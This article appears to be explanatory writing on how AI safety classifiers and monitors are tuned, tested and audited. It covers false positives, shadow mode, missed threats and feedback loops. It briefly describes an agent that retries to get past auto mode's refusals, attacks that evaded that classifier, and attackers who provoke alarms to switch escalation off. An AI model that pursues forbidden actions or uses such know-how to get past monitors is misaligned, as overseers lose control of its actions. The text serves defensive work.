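Some runs have no person available to answer. Auto mode used to end such a run when it reached a limit, but it now refuses the action and lets Claude continue. This avoids ending harmless runs, but it also gives more attempts to an agent that keeps pursuing a forbidden result. In Anthropic's small test, the classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% in three attempts and 84% in ten.

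OpenAI's measures range from a short delay to a permanent block. For GPT-5, OpenAI may hold back a response until it passes another check. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI emails a warning and cuts off access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Customers suspended for seven days under its cybersecurity checks can ask support to restore their access sooner, which helps only if support decides before the seven days are up.

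When the GPT-5 checks find a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the individual's identifier, and it says it can't currently reverse the block. A block that can't be reversed needs independent confirmation. In the earlier example with three possible actions, the service suspended about 24 innocent users and 51 attackers a day. If those suspensions were permanent, nearly 9,000 innocent users a year would lose access.

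If a reviewer cleared 95% of the innocent users and upheld 90% of the correct suspensions, about 440 innocent users a year would still lose access, and five attackers a day would get it back. A temporary suspension can prevent harm during the review. The reviewer should judge the evidence before seeing the classifiers' outputs and should have information that the classifiers lacked. Otherwise, the reviewer may repeat their mistake.

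Appeals can also help an operator find which requests repeatedly cause false alarms. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks users whose benign requests are repeatedly blocked to send the exact safety message, the time and the request ID. But many people don't appeal, so the number of successful appeals is only a lower bound on the number of mistakes.

### Running the rule without acting on it

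In shadow mode, a system records what a rule would have done but doesn't act on it. Cunningham and colleagues tested Constitutional Classifiers++ this way for a month. Pelsser and colleagues recommend a similar option for routers, called "Calculate But Do Not Damp", so operators can adjust the settings without cutting off any routes.

A shadow test of threshold escalation has to track whether each account would have been escalated. When an item would have raised an alarm, the program marks the account as escalated and applies the lower threshold to its next items. Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores, so an operator can save them once and replay them under many rules. A filter chain needs extra work because its downstream classifier normally scores only flagged items.

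Shadow mode can't show how people or AI agents would respond to a block. A blocked user might give up, or might rephrase the request several times and set off more alarms. So the operator needs to follow the shadow test with a small live trial.

The operator should measure false positives separately in the normal and escalated states. An overall rate of 0.2% could combine 0.1% in the normal state with 1.1% in the escalated state. The accounts in the two states may also send different kinds of messages. A shadow test can separate this difference from the effect of the threshold by applying both thresholds to both groups. It might give results like these:

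| Harmless messages from | False positive rate at 3.09 | False positive rate at 2.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the normal state | 0.1% | 1% |
| Accounts in the escalated state | 0.5% | 4% |

If each escalation lasts 50 checks, the reproduction number is about 0.45 in the first row and 1.75 in the second, where it is high enough for false alarms to multiply. Testing on average users would not reveal this, because the users who enter the escalated state are those whose harmless messages look most suspicious.

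### When a test finds no errors

A test that finds no false positives doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent harmless cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is

*3 ÷ number of harmless cases*

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30, and advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applies the rule to a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they needed a comparison group to see whether it increased the risk.

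For safeguards, the rule gives the following limits:

| Harmless cases without a false positive | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The cases have to be independent and typical of real use. A test of 3,000 messages from ten people is weak evidence about people who do different work. If the sample includes only 60 messages from biologists, the upper bound for biologists' messages is 5%, however many other messages the sample contains.

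The same limit applies to accounts that never leave the escalated state. If all 300 test accounts leave on time, up to 1% of accounts could still get stuck, or 10,000 in a service with a million accounts.

Testers also need new cases after each round of changes. After Apollo Research, a UK safety startup, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Retesting only the attacks that had got past the old version would not have revealed this loss.

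### What reviewers never see

Reviewers who check only flagged items can measure precision, but they can't find misses. Under the example service's best policy, they would see the 85 threats the classifiers catch each day and none of the 15 the classifiers miss. If the service labeled every unflagged item harmless, its detection rate would appear to be 100%. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to let similar threats through.

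Closer checking can also make a group look more dangerous than it is. Because the lower threshold catches 75% of threats instead of 46%, an escalated attacker would appear to send 1.6 times as many threats as an identical attacker in the normal state. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe the same bias in drug studies, where closer monitoring finds more side effects.

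*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how such records can mislead a system that learns from them. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In the paper's model, an officer visits one of two neighborhoods each day, with the odds based on the crimes recorded in each. A crime enters the record only if the officer is there to find it.

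If the officer discovers crime on 10% of visits to one neighborhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets virtually all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on the starting records, so patrols can stay uneven even though the neighborhoods are the same. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, the correct split between two areas was 57% to 43%, but the system eventually sent every patrol to one of them. Adding residents' crime reports reduced the error but didn't remove it.

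Sending the officer to a random neighborhood each day would reveal the true rates. Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct the records without changing the patrols. If 90% of visits go to one neighborhood, the system keeps only 10% of the crimes that officers discover there and 90% of those they discover in the other. This cancels the effect of the unequal visits. The correction depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go, which they may not do in practice.

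A safeguard can create the same loop if it reviews escalated accounts more often and then trains on the threats it finds there. A short trial may not reveal the problem. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period than the older practice of sending patrols to known hot spots, but its bias grew faster. In contrast to earlier studies, it sometimes sent too many patrols to White neighborhoods. Designers therefore can't assume they know which group a loop will affect.

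User reports can't replace audits. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where fewer victims reported crimes.

### Random audits

Random audits of unflagged items can find misses, but they require large samples when threats are rare. In the example service, about one unflagged item in 66,000 is a missed threat. Reviewers would have to check nearly 200,000 random items for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they checked 3,000 and found none, they still couldn't rule out up to 1,000 missed threats a day, ten times the number of threats that actually exist.

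An audit can find more missed threats by sampling the riskiest groups more heavily. About seven of the day's 15 missed threats are among the 9,400 items that the upstream classifier flagged and the downstream classifier cleared. Another six are among the 22,500 items with no upstream alarm and a downstream score between 2 and 3.85. Checking 3,000 items from each group would find about three missed threats in total and take a month at 200 reviews a day.

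To estimate the total number of misses, the operator divides the number found in each group by the share of that group that reviewers checked, then adds the results. If reviewers checked a third of a group, each miss they found would count as three. They should also check a small random sample of the other unflagged items, because a new kind of threat might get a low score from both classifiers. Mixing some flagged items into the audit, without telling reviewers which they are, makes it harder for them to assume everything is harmless.

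### A short test plan

After the shadow test, an operator can measure the reproduction number directly by injecting false alarms. The operator injects one alarm into each of 200 volunteer accounts with harmless traffic, which lowers the threshold for the next 50 checks. Another 200 similar accounts stay at the usual threshold. If the false positive rate is 1.1% in the first group and 0.1% in the second, the first will have about 110 false alarms and the second about 10. The 100 extra alarms, divided by the 200 injected ones, give a reproduction number of 0.5, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 0.6.

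The operator should repeat this test with heavy users and with people whose work resembles a threat, such as biologists. The operator can also use the same accounts to check whether escalations end on time. Even if all 200 return to normal, up to 1.5% of accounts could still stay escalated past their limit, so the live system also needs an alert for any that do.

The operator also has to set a level at which escalation switches off automatically. A useful measure is the share of all checks made at the lower threshold. In the earlier example, this share was 10% when each alarm affected the next 50 items, but 90% when it affected the next 90. A limit of 20% corresponds to a reproduction number of about 0.67 and would stop the growth early.

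At that point, the system should restore the usual threshold for users' later items and alert a person, who decides when to restart escalation. It can keep the lower threshold for individual items that the upstream classifier has just flagged, because that can't start a chain reaction. While escalation is off, the service will catch 46% of a persistent attacker's threats instead of 75%. An attacker could provoke alarms to switch it off deliberately. With a million checks a day and 50 checks per alarm, about 1,000 provoked alarms a day would raise the share from 10% to 20%. Separate limits for each large customer would keep one flooded account from switching off escalation for everyone.
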